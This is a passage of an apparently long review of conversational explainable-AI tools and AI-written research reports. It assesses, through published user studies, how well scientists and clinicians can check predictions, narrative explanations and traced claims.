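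Newer systems use tool calling. Developers give a general-purpose language model a list of functions, describing what each does and what inputs it needs, and the language model chooses one and fills in the inputs. SimXAI has 11 functions, including ones for explaining a prediction, testing a change and reporting the accuracy of the model being explained. If an input is missing, SimXAI looks for it earlier in the conversation and otherwise asks the user. In *Explainability Assistant*, Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026) built a similar system with 20 functions for forecasts of a building's energy use.

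| System and test | Number of questions | Parsed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| SimXAI, single questions | 462 | 86% |
| SimXAI, short conversations | 26 | 88% |
| SimXAI, full conversations | 71 | 92.5% to 96% |
| Explainability Assistant, energy, best of four language models | 100 in each of two sets | 93% to 94% |
| Explainability Assistant, energy, two weakest language models | 100 in each of two sets | 74% to 79% |
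| Explainability Assistant, heart disease, best of six language models | 343 | 90% |

These figures look better than TalkToModel's, but each comes from a different set of questions, and SimXAI's measure only whether it chose the right function. On the energy questions, two of the four language models did about as well as TalkToModel, so tool calling doesn't guarantee an improvement.

Parsing errors are worrying because the system can give a correct answer to the wrong question. In the heart disease tests, *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) found that when a user did not specify a patient, two of the language models sometimes picked patient 0 or 1 without mentioning it. When a request conflicted with the earlier conversation, the best language model handled 13 of 15 cases correctly and another handled only 2. A chemist who has discussed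 several molecules with such a system could easily receive an accurate number for the wrong molecule.

Her question about the hydroxyl group is also ambiguous. She could mean replacing the group with hydrogen, which lowers the molecular weight, or capping it with a methyl group, which raises it. The Explainability Assistant lists the functions it runs and describes what it is about to do, so a user who reads that description can catch a misunderstanding.

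The language model can also make mistakes when it puts the result into words. In a test of 71 questions, SimXAI's answers matched the output of the underlying tools 93.6% of the time for a model of sentiment in text and 91.5% for a model of heart rate. If these errors are independent of parsing errors, between one in eight and one in five answers would be wrong for one reason or the other. SimXAI used a language model with only 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better.

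The heart disease version of the Explainability Assistant avoids this second kind of error because fixed templates display the results and its language model never receives them. This design also keeps patient records away from outside companies, but it makes the answers less direct. One participant noticed that the assistant tended to return a ranked table when asked for the single most important factor.

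Neither design can correct a misleading explanation method, and Nguyen and colleagues stress that their test measures only faithfulness to the tool's output. A what-if question is safer in this respect because its answer is the model's output for a stated input.

### Finding answers

People seem to find information more easily with a better conversational system. Nguyen and colleagues asked 30 lay participants to answer nine multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, using both the original TalkToModel and a version in which SimXAI handled the conversation. Both versions used the same prediction model and explanations. Participants answered 92.1% of the questions correctly with SimXAI and 59.0% with TalkToModel, and 80% preferred SimXAI. The effect is large, but the tools could supply the answer to every question. The study therefore shows that people could get information from the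 system. It does not show that they could use that information to judge whether a prediction was right.

Comparisons with a dashboard, which shows explanations as charts and menus, are less clear. Krjutškov and colleagues recruited three energy specialists with 10 to 20 years of experience, who are among the few domain experts studied in this literature. Each specialist answered five questions per interface. Together they answered all 15 correctly with the Explainability Assistant and 14 with a dashboard. All three used the dashboard first, so they had more practice by the time they used the assistant. They all gave the assistant the highest rating for ease of use.

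Barbu and colleagues varied the order in their heart disease study. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five because their answers showed signs of AI assistance or other misconduct. The remaining five were mostly students. Both interfaces used the same decision tree, which was 80% accurate on test patients, and the same explanation methods. The median participant rated the assistant two points higher than the dashboard, on a five-point scale, for ease of use, clarity and understanding. Median ratings of trust and likelihood of future use were no higher for the assistant. The participant with the most clinical experience rated the two interfaces equally on everything.

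The most useful result for a scientist came from asking which feature contributed most to a particular patient's prediction. With the assistant, four of the five participants named the feature with the largest SHAP value for that patient. With the dashboard, all five named the feature that mattered most across all patients, because the charts for one patient and for all patients were side by side. A chemist could make the same mistake by assuming that the features that matter most for predicting solubility in general also matter most for her own molecule. But when asked what kind of model made the predictions, one participant using the assistant named Gemini, the language model that ran the chat, instead of the decision tree. Someone who makes that mistake may judge the predictions by how well the chat is written.

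All three participants who gave follow-up interviews wanted a combination of chat and dashboard.

### Do people make better decisions?

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) ran a much larger study that measured decisions. They recruited 306 crowdworkers to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, participants decided alone, then saw the model's prediction and could change their decision. The model was right in seven of the ten cases, while people working alone in a pilot study were right about 60% of the time.

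The researchers divided participants into five groups of 61 or 62:

- The control group saw only the prediction.
- The dashboard group could also open five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and a tool for rerunning the model on an edited applicant.
- The scripted chat group got the same explanations by choosing questions from buttons and menus.
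- The steered chat group used the scripted chat with added prompts to examine the features they had named as most important to their own decision.
- The language-model chat group could type any question to an agent based on GPT-4, which called the same explanation tools.

The last group was a later addition and was not part of the preregistered plan.

| | Control | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Steered chat | Language-model chat |
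|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Right predictions accepted | 76% | 86% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 70% | 85% | 87% | 85% | 93% |
| Switched to the model's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
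| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

The acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions follow from the first two rows, because each decision had only two options and the model was right seven times in ten. Rounding could change them by a percentage point or two.

The dashboard and all the chats made people accept more predictions, whether right or wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and no group reached the 70% that participants would have scored by always agreeing with the model. The scripted chat helped most when participants had started with a wrong answer, although the overall test for that measure was not significant at the study's stricter threshold for multiple comparisons.

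People who used the language-model chat accepted a larger share of the wrong predictions than of the right ones. The choice of cases may partly explain this, since the model was highly confident in two of its three wrong predictions. But the control group saw the same cases and accepted far fewer of the wrong predictions. People who used the language-model chat were also significantly less likely than dashboard users to keep a right answer when the model was wrong (11% against 29%). The difference from the scripted chat was smaller, and He and colleagues do not report it as significant. Each person's score on this measure depends on at most three cases, so only the group averages mean much.

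He and colleagues expected conversation to improve understanding, but their tests do not support the claim in their abstract that it did. Self-rated understanding did not differ significantly among the dashboard, scripted chat and steered chat groups. When the researchers compared the features participants named as most important with the model's SHAP ranking, the language-model chat group did significantly worse than every other group that received explanations.

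The effects on trust were also modest. Of three trust scales, only the one measuring whether the system seemed understandable and predictable showed a significant effect. The dashboard, scripted chat and steered chat groups all scored higher on it than the control group, with no significant difference among the three. The language-model chat group, which followed wrong advice most often, reported slightly less trust than the other groups with explanations, but the difference was not significant.

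### An illusion of explanatory depth?

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil's 2002 term for people's tendency to believe they understand how something works more deeply than they do. On this account, exploring the explanations made participants feel that they understood the model, so they trusted its predictions too much. The researchers inferred this from the pattern of results and did not measure the illusion directly.

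If they are right, the language-model chat group should have understood the model poorly while thinking they understood it well. The group's choice of important features matched the SHAP ranking worst, which fits the prediction of poor understanding. Their ratings fit the prediction of confidence less well, because they rated the system as slightly less understandable and predictable than the other groups with explanations did.

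The correlations across participants are also mixed.

| | Self-rated understanding of the features | Match with the SHAP ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Agreement with the model | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Keeping a right answer when the model was wrong | −0.29 | −0.30 |

People who felt they understood the features better were more likely to give up a right answer and were no more accurate overall, as we would expect if their understanding were an illusion. But people whose choice of features matched the model's, as measured by SHAP, were just as likely to give up a right answer. If false understanding were the main problem, real understanding should have made this less likely. One possible reason it didn't is that the SHAP match partly measures whether people had adopted the model's reasons, and people who adopt its reasons will tend to adopt its conclusions too.

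A general tendency to trust technology could also explain some of the pattern. It correlated with self-rated understanding (0.34) and with giving up right answers (0.19), so people who trust technology more may have scored higher on both.

The language-model chat differed from the others in further ways. Some participants asked it whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy, so they may have treated it as a second adviser who agreed with the first. They also spent an average of 62 minutes on a study that was supposed to take 30, and may have become tired. Fluent text can also raise confidence without making people feel that they understand more. The illusion is a plausible part of the explanation, but the data don't separate it from these other possible causes. A direct test would compare how well participants say they understand the model with how accurately they then predict its output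 for several altered applicants.

### Telling users what an explanation cannot show

People can also misread an explanation by drawing a conclusion it doesn't support. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored credit applications. Participants usually read the displayed information correctly, but when a question went beyond the explanation, they rarely noticed, and instead made up a rule to answer it. For example, some assumed that if a feature had lowered the score, increasing that feature would raise it. The chemist would make the same kind of error if she concluded from the hydroxyl group's +0.6 that a second hydroxyl group would also raise the prediction.

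Showing participants more explanations did not reliably help. On a dashboard, they often relied on a favourite chart and used the others to confirm what they already believed. A chat that only answered each question with the right kind of explanation had a similar weakness, because participants were never told why their earlier conclusion was unsupported.

The researchers therefore built the Explanation Navigator, which compares each question with a written record of what the current explanation can and cannot show. If that explanation can't answer the question, the tool tells the user why and provides one that can. It would tell the chemist that a SHAP value describes the current molecule and does not show the effect of adding a group. It would then rerun the model on the molecule with a second hydroxyl group added.

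In an online experiment, 316 mostly non-technical participants saw either SHAP-style feature contributions or curves showing how the score changes as one feature varies. One third saw only the explanation, with a short note on what it showed. Another third used a chat that warned them about unsupported conclusions, and the rest used the full Navigator. All participants then answered questions about new applicants without the chat. The correct answer to some questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

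| | Explanation only | With warnings | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised unsupported conclusions, feature contributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Recognised unsupported conclusions, curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Answered supported questions correctly, feature contributions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

The full Navigator improved recognition of unsupported conclusions by 37 percentage points for feature contributions and 44 for curves. These effects are large and lasted at least until the chat was removed. Participants' answers to supported questions also improved, which suggests that they hadn't just learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. Chat users spent about six minutes longer on the study, so extra practice may account for some of the gain. Even with the full Navigator, people missed more than a third of the unsupported conclusions.

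The experiment's results are about how people read explanations. It did not test whether participants could tell right predictions from wrong ones, and it included no group of experts. Still, 77.5% of the questions that participants asked the chats went beyond the explanation they were shown, which suggests that a system without such warnings would leave many misunderstandings uncorrected.

### Questions for the model and questions for the laboratory

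A conversation with the prediction model can settle questions about the model itself, but whether it can settle any about the molecule depends on which measurements the system can access.

| The chemist's question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| What would the model predict without the hydroxyl group? | Rerunning the model |
| What is the smallest change that would raise the prediction to −3.2? | Searching over altered inputs, then checking that the resulting molecule can exist |
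| How far off is the model on similar molecules? | Existing test data, if the system can search it |
| Do molecules like this one dissolve less well without the hydroxyl group? | Existing measurements of closely matched pairs, or new ones |
| Why does the hydroxyl group matter? | Experiments or physical calculations that separate the possible mechanisms |
| Is −3.8 right for this molecule? | Measuring its solubility |

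The third question is probably the most useful to ask before starting the synthesis. Both SimXAI and the Explainability Assistant can report a model's overall accuracy, but that does not answer the question. If the data set contains few compounds close to hers, questioning the model cannot make up for the missing data.

Rerunning the model can help a chemist decide what to measure. Suppose it predicts that capping the hydroxyl group would lower log solubility by 0.8, and she already has several related compounds with and without the cap. Measuring those pairs would take much less time than making the new molecule, and would show whether the predicted effect holds in that series. She would want to measure more than one pair, since one could easily match the prediction by chance.

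## Can a scientist trace each claim to its evidence?

Some systems now write a whole research report instead of explaining one prediction. The chemist could upload her laboratory's solubility measurements in the evening, ask why some of her compounds dissolve poorly, and read several pages of findings the next morning. Since she did none of the analysis, she needs a way to trace each sentence to the code, data or paper that supports it.

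The best-documented attempt to provide this is Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific. As Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe it, a run goes like this:

1. A scientist supplies a data set and a research objective.
2. Kosmos starts up to ten tasks at once. Some go to an agent (a language model that uses software tools on its own) that analyses the data in a notebook, a file that keeps code and its output together. Others go to an agent that searches for papers and reads them.
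3. Kosmos adds a summary of each result to a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks.
4. After up to 12 hours of such cycles, it writes three or four reports. Each statement links to a notebook or a paper.

An average run produces 42,000 lines of code and covers 1,500 papers. Claims can be linked to their evidence because the shared record keeps each result attached to the task that produced it.

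Kosmos sometimes trains and explains prediction models. In a run on solar cells, it fitted a random forest to manufacturing conditions and ranked them by SHAP value. Readers of the report can open the notebook and inspect the model, the data and the SHAP values, none of which come with an ordinary narrative. Someone still has to check the work for errors. The instructions for this run included a warning that Kosmos had previously miscalculated a measure of cell performance from the raw data.

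### How outside scientists rated Kosmos

Mitchener and colleagues asked expert scientists to mark each of 102 statements from three reports as supported or refuted. The raters' task depended on the type of statement. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | What the rater did | Supported | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Tried to reproduce it with their own code | 47 of 55 (85.5%) | 8 |
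| Literature | Looked for support in published papers | 23 of 28 (82.1%) | 5 |
| Interpretation | Judged whether it was a reasonable inference from the results | 11 of 19 (57.9%) | 8 |
| All | | 81 of 102 (79.4%) | 21 |

Raters had instructions not to open the links or use them as evidence, so the ratings measure how often the statements were right, not how often a link led to supporting evidence. When raters were unsure because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked again. An ordinary reader can't count on that help.

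The refuted examples, from a report on how cooling protects the brains of mice, show that different types of statement fail in different ways. In one data statement, the agent claimed a strong correlation between two substances, but the rater found that it had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice and that the real correlation was weak. In a literature statement, the agent claimed that the molecule carnosine has a specialised role at the cell membrane. The rater objected that carnosine dissolves in water and found little support for the claim.

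The refuted interpretation concerned a small shift in membrane composition. Polyunsaturated lipids made up 31% of one lipid class in the cooled mice and 30% in the mice kept warm. Kosmos presented the difference as an adaptation that could help preserve the membranes. The rater pointed out that the control mice fell in between and that the change might be too small to matter.

The sample had only 19 interpretations, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The 57.9% may also be too high, because raters had to assume that the results behind each interpretation were correct. If each interpretation depends on one data result, and the two kinds of error are independent, only about half of the interpretations would be both reasonable and based on a correct result.

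These figures describe the 2025 system. Edison has since rebuilt Kosmos as an agent that writes its own code and talks with the scientist during the work, according to *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026), which gives no new accuracy ratings.

### Where to check first

Nobody can check every claim in such a report. A run produces roughly 75 to 100 claims, and 15 to 20 of them would be wrong at the error rate the raters found. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a person would need about four months to do the same reading and analysis.

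Interpretations are the best claims to check first. Checking all 19 in the sample would have uncovered 8 of the 21 errors, whereas finding 8 errors among the data statements meant checking 55 of them. Judging an inference is also usually quicker than rerunning an analysis. Links help least with interpretations, because a notebook can show that two quantities rise together but seldom why.

Suppose the chemist's report concludes that tight crystal packing limits solubility in her series. It links to a notebook in which compounds with more aromatic rings dissolve less well, and to a paper on the melting points of flat molecules. She can object without opening either link, because extra rings also add molecular weight and the report has not separated the two effects. If the inference had held up, she would next check whether the notebook used the right compounds and whether the paper supports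 the sentence that cites it. An accurate reference can still fail to support a mechanism, as happened with XpertAI's citations.

A data statement can be reproducible and still mean very little. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. For each, they asked how often randomly chosen genes would do as well as the ones Kosmos had picked.

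- Kosmos proposed that the activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation. The correlation was weak and negative, and 76% of random five-gene sets had one at least as strong.
- It proposed two genes as predictors of the radiation response in breast cancer cells. One, OGT, did no better than many random genes. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.4% of random genes matched.
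- It proposed 12 genes for predicting whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. They ranked patients by risk better than 98% of random sets, but the size of their effect was unremarkable.

Nusrat and Nusrat count these as one false result, one good discovery (CDO1) and one uncertain result. "False" is too strong for the first, which rested on four cell lines and could hardly have reached significance whether or not the effect was real. The CDO1 finding still needs new data, because Nusrat and Nusrat tested it on the data Kosmos had used. Comparing a result with random genes is good practice, and it is much easier when a link leads to the data and code.

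Links also can't show what another run would have found. Mitchener and colleagues warn that repeated runs may not make the same discoveries and that the wording of the objective affects the direction of the research. SHAP values are similarly unstable across background samples, and the remedy here is similar. Scientists can run the system again and see which findings recur.

### A real number from the wrong run

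*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) shows why a program can't trace numbers to their evidence by searching the files for them. The researchers studied papers from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine AI agents each attempted follow-up research on 15 recent scientific papers. The benchmark's organisers released every file the agents produced, so the researchers could look for the origin of each number.

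They labelled 256 numbers by hand, of which 211 were reported results. For 158 of these, they found a matching result in the files. Of the other 53, only 6 had no source, and 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

| What the agent's paper reported | What the number really was |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | A standard deviation from a different test |
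| An accuracy score of 0.9992 for the new method | The score of the method it was supposed to beat |
| An average over three runs | The result of one run |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A computing time of 1.57 seconds |

A search only for the number accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims. The chemist could be misled in the same way if her report gives a typical error of 0.58 on test molecules and she finds 0.58 in the files, where it is actually the error on the training molecules.

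Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around each number. It is an ordinary program with no language model. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number, then scores the match between the contexts:

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

Here $C$ is the set of words around the number in the paper, and $E$ is the set of words in the entry's label and file path. The score is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have no words in common. The program then repeats the search, replacing the number in the sentence with up to ten slightly different decoys, such as 0.4573 or 0.4593 for 0.4583. It certifies the reported number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

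Across all the labelled results, 78 of the 85 numbers it certified (92%) were traceable. On papers the researchers had set aside for a final test, 27 of 29 were traceable, but it certified only an estimated 23% of the numbers in those papers.

The other 77% may still be correct. Of the 126 labelled results that the checker did not certify, 80 were traceable. Often the sentence contained several numbers, which weakened the match, or another entry happened to score higher. A scientist who discarded every uncertified number would lose more traceable numbers than untraceable ones.

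Given the same evidence, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 had the opposite weakness. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. Of the 129 results not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. It seems sensible to accept what both methods accept and have a person check the rest. Preventing unsupported numbers would be better still, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert values directly from clearly labelled result files instead of retyping them.

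The proportions come from one benchmark and may not hold for a system like Kosmos. Certification means only that a number matches its recorded source, so the experiment behind it could still be badly designed.

A claim can also fail to match the analysis behind it. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, distinguish between the claim in a paper, the script or proof that is run, and the resulting verdict. Suppose the claim is that extra rings lower solubility in the chemist's series, but the script tests every compound in the database. A significant result would be correct but would answer a different question. They suggest translating each script literally back into a sentence to compare with the claim, and changing one assumption or data point that ought to matter to see whether the result changes. They have demonstrated the approach on only two claims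 so far.

### Being able to trace a claim and doing it

All of this helps only if readers use it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) report one of the few experiments with domain scientists, which involved 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Participants edited two drafts that a language model had written about research on Mars missions, and could question a chatbot about the four papers involved. For one draft, they had ordinary source links that opened the passage behind a sentence. For the other, they had the PaperTrail tool, which splits the chatbot's answer into claims and matches each to claims in the papers. It marks unsupported claims and lists relevant points that the answer left out.

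| | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the draft (1 = unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own edits and text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability fell significantly with PaperTrail, but participants kept about as much of the draft as before, and their confidence did not change significantly. People who trusted the model more also tended to keep more of its text when they had ordinary links (a correlation of 0.57), but there was almost no such relationship with PaperTrail (0.06).

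Lack of time is a likely reason the participants didn't act on their doubts. The researchers suggested 20 minutes per draft, and PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure, and one reported relying on the AI more because of it. The papers were also unfamiliar to them, which made errors harder to spot. They might have acted on their doubts if they had been working in their own field on a decision that mattered to them.

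The study can't show whether the doubts were justified. Nobody assessed the quality of the edited texts, so keeping 75% of a draft could have been a good decision or a poor one. Both versions had links, so the study compared finer links with coarser ones and didn't test a version without links. The researchers also excluded 12 people who had completed the study, some because they had rushed through without using the tools. This makes sense in an experiment, but some people in laboratories rush too, so the remaining participants may check more than usual.

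In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) watched 15 researchers, mostly doctoral students, think aloud as they explored the literature near their own fields. The participants used a tool of their choice, then Research Rabbit, which finds related papers, and Elicit, which summarises them. Eleven had to keep rebuilding their trust by checking outputs. Eight checked details such as names, years and citations by hand, sometimes more than once. Ten used AI only for low-stakes tasks.

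Participants relied on what they already knew to check claims. One compared the error bars in a plot with those from earlier projects. Others trusted a paper more because they recognised its authors, which can help them judge the paper but not whether it supports the AI's sentence. One participant had seen real citations that were unrelated to the topic, and checking that a reference exists would not catch those.

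These researchers had sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, worked with material close to their own research, and explained each step to an observer. Any of these conditions could have made them check more than the NASA participants did. Gautam and colleagues did not record whether the outputs the researchers came to trust were more accurate than the ones they rejected, so the study describes how researchers build trust but does not show that the trust was well placed.

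## Do experts judge predictions better when they read a narrative?

A direct test would give experts a mix of right and wrong predictions, with and without a narrative, and count their correct decisions. He and colleagues ran a test like this with crowdworkers, who did no better with explanations. Comparable experiments with trained readers come mostly from medicine. According to *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025), studies with clinicians typically have fewer than 25 participants. Explanations usually raise the clinicians' trust and confidence, which could happen whether or not their judgement improves.

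Like domain scientists, doctors know more about the phenomenon than about the model, but their task is different. A doctor reading a scan usually picks from known diagnoses, often in about a minute, while a chemist has days to think about a molecule that nobody has made.

### Text, highlighting or both

In the most informative of these experiments, *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 medical students and doctors, mainly in the United Kingdom and Romania. All had some training in reading chest X-rays and the most senior were training as radiologists, but none was a specialist. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered that it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The researchers chose the cases so that the suggestion was right 70% of the time, according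 to the majority view of three experienced radiologists.

Participants saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions:

- the suggestion alone
- the suggestion with highlighting, a heat map of the image regions that most influenced it
- the suggestion with a text that described the evidence for it
- the suggestion with both highlighting and text

The same classifier produced the suggestions in all four conditions, although the researchers told participants they were using four different models. The text came from a model trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so it had a radiologist's vocabulary and hedging. That model wrote each text to fit the finding the classifier had already chosen, so wrong suggestions also came with supporting evidence.

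Accuracy across all the X-rays did not differ significantly between the conditions. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants who had only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who had both text and highlighting, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who had only highlighting. Overall, participants with only text agreed with the AI in 67.3% of cases, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other conditions.

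Participants liked the text anyway.

| | No explanation | Highlighting | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average preference rank (1 = best) | 2.98 | 3.11 | 1.85 | 2.05 |
| Share who ranked it first | 14% | 7% | 39% | 40% |
| Seconds per X-ray | 36.0 | 39.6 | 42.8 | 43.1 |

They also guessed that the model with highlighting was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate. Most of the user studies of narratives described earlier measured preferences like these. A developer who relied on such preferences would have chosen text alone, which is the wrong choice for catching errors.

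### When the explanation is better or worse than the advice

An explanation can be good or bad whether or not the advice is correct. To study this, Kayser and colleagues had the three radiologists rate how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. When a suggestion was wrong, they rated how well the explanation pointed out signs that would be relevant to the suggested finding. For example, a text might correctly describe a hazy patch in the lower left lung but support a wrong suggestion of pneumonia. These ratings measure clinical accuracy, not faithfulness, so a highly rated text could still misdescribe what the classifier computed.

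The researchers split the explanations at the median rating, which gave four combinations.

| Advice | Explanation | Kayser's term | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | More accurate | Convincing | In an example with pneumonia, participants did very well, especially with text. |
| Right | Less accurate | Confusing | Participants with text alone were 6.6 points more accurate than with highlighting and 5.7 points more accurate than with both. |
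| Wrong | More accurate | Misleading | Participants with text alone were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation. |
| Wrong | Less accurate | Revealing | In an example with a partly collapsed lung, the poor explanations helped participants notice the error. |

Text explanations did well on the confusing cases because participants tended to agree with the AI even when the text was poor, and the AI happened to be right on those X-rays. The same tendency made text explanations do badly when the AI's advice was wrong.

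An inaccurate heat map seems to warn people of a wrong suggestion better than an inaccurate text explanation does. When participants correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated less accurate heat maps as more useful, presumably because a bright patch over an irrelevant part of the chest looks wrong. The researchers found no such pattern for text explanations.

Convincing and revealing explanations are helpful because their quality matches that of the advice. On these cases, participants were more accurate with both text and highlighting than with no explanation (by 6.3 points), text alone (7.1 points) or highlighting alone (4.5 points). This advantage remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but some of the study's other effects did not. On confusing and misleading cases, participants tended to do worse with an explanation than without one, at least when it included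 highlighting. Someone reading an X-ray can't know which kind of case it is, so it is hard to get the benefit on some cases without the harm on others.

The chemist's narrative about the molecule that turned out to form an unusually stable crystal was accurate, but it was a misleading explanation in this sense. Language models could make misleading explanations more common. If a predictive model has learned something odd, a narrative that reports it faithfully would be a revealing explanation. The explanation becomes misleading if the language model changes an unexpected sign to the expected one, or keeps the unexpected sign and invents a reason for it.

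It is not entirely clear which suggestions were wrong, because the three radiologists agreed only moderately, even after the researchers removed the cases with the sharpest disagreements.

### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

A later trial, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), reported a benefit from text. It recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans, and typed the diagnosis as free text. One group worked without AI support. The other three saw output from GPT-4, which had received the same description and scans, each in a different format: a short answer with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a single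 diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the group | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Cases in which GPT-4's first answer was right (of 20) | 15 | 13 | 16 |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no support | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed right advice with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed right advice with an incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
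| Followed wrong advice with an incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Compared with no support, only the gain of 12.2 points was significant. Much of that gain may come from having any advice at all, so the comparison with the short answer is a better measure of the reasoning's effect. The gain over the short answer was 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

The table only partly supports Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the language model's errors. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong advice much less often than those who read the list, but about as often as those who read the short answer. They differed from the short-answer group in following right advice more often when its explanation contained mistakes.

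The advice was also more accurate, since GPT-4 got one more answer in 20 right when asked to reason step by step. If few radiologists could solve that case alone, and about 90% of them followed the advice, the extra right answer would raise the group's accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points, even if no one got better at judging the advice.

The researchers tried two ways to remove this advantage. In a regression that controlled for whether each suggested diagnosis and explanation was correct, the odds of a radiologist making the right diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the short answer. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which the suggested diagnoses and explanations were equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. Accuracy on those cases was 90% with the short answer, 96% with the list and 94%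 with the reasoning. Since the list group usually followed wrong advice, the advice must have been right in nearly all of these cases, so they show little about how well radiologists catch errors.

The poor result for the list is perhaps the clearest finding. One patient, a 59-year-old woman with a mass in an eye that had been blind for years and tumours in her liver and spine, had a melanoma of the eye that had spread. The step-by-step answer named it and the short answer mentioned it as a possibility, but the list of five diagnoses omitted it. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options makes people less likely to think of others. A narrative that offers several mechanisms for a molecule's low solubility could have the same effect on a chemist if it omits the real one.

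GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups. A radiologist who had copied every step-by-step answer would have been right in 80% of cases.

These participants are more experienced than those in any other experiment with text, and free-text answers are closer to scientific work than yes-or-no choices. However, GPT-4 was explaining its own diagnosis. When a language model writes a narrative from SHAP values, it describes a different model, which it has not run and cannot correct.

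### Chains from a drug to a disease

TxGNN's task is closer to what scientists do, because its predictions are testable hypotheses. Huang, Chandak and colleagues built it to suggest existing drugs for diseases that lack treatments (*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, 2024). It learns from a knowledge graph, a database of about 8 million known relations among 123,527 items such as drugs, diseases and genes.

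A neural network gives each item a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it with information from the item's neighbours in the graph. The score for disease $i$ and drug $j$ is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\sum_k h_{i,k}\, w_k\, h_{j,k}\right)}$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the two lists and $w_k$ are weights that the network learned for the relation "this drug treats this disease". If researchers know little about a disease, TxGNN also borrows information from diseases that share many of its neighbours.

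The score doesn't explain the prediction, so a second component identifies the relations that the score depends on. It assigns each relation an importance between 0 and 1, and the goal is to keep as few relations as possible while preserving the prediction. It then displays a chain of the important relations that connect the drug to the disease.

Huang and colleagues checked these importance values by rerunning the model on parts of the graph. When they kept only the relations that scored above 0.5, about 15% of the total, the model's accuracy at ranking drugs barely changed, from 0.890 to 0.886 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.628 when they kept only the other 85%. This is good evidence that the high-scoring relations matter to the model overall, although it does not test each chain.

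One example concerns a rare disease in which a fault in the gene *AVPR2* makes the body retain too much water. TxGNN ranked amyl nitrite among its top five drugs, with this chain:

> the disease – *AVPR2* – congestive heart failure – *NPR1* – amyl nitrite

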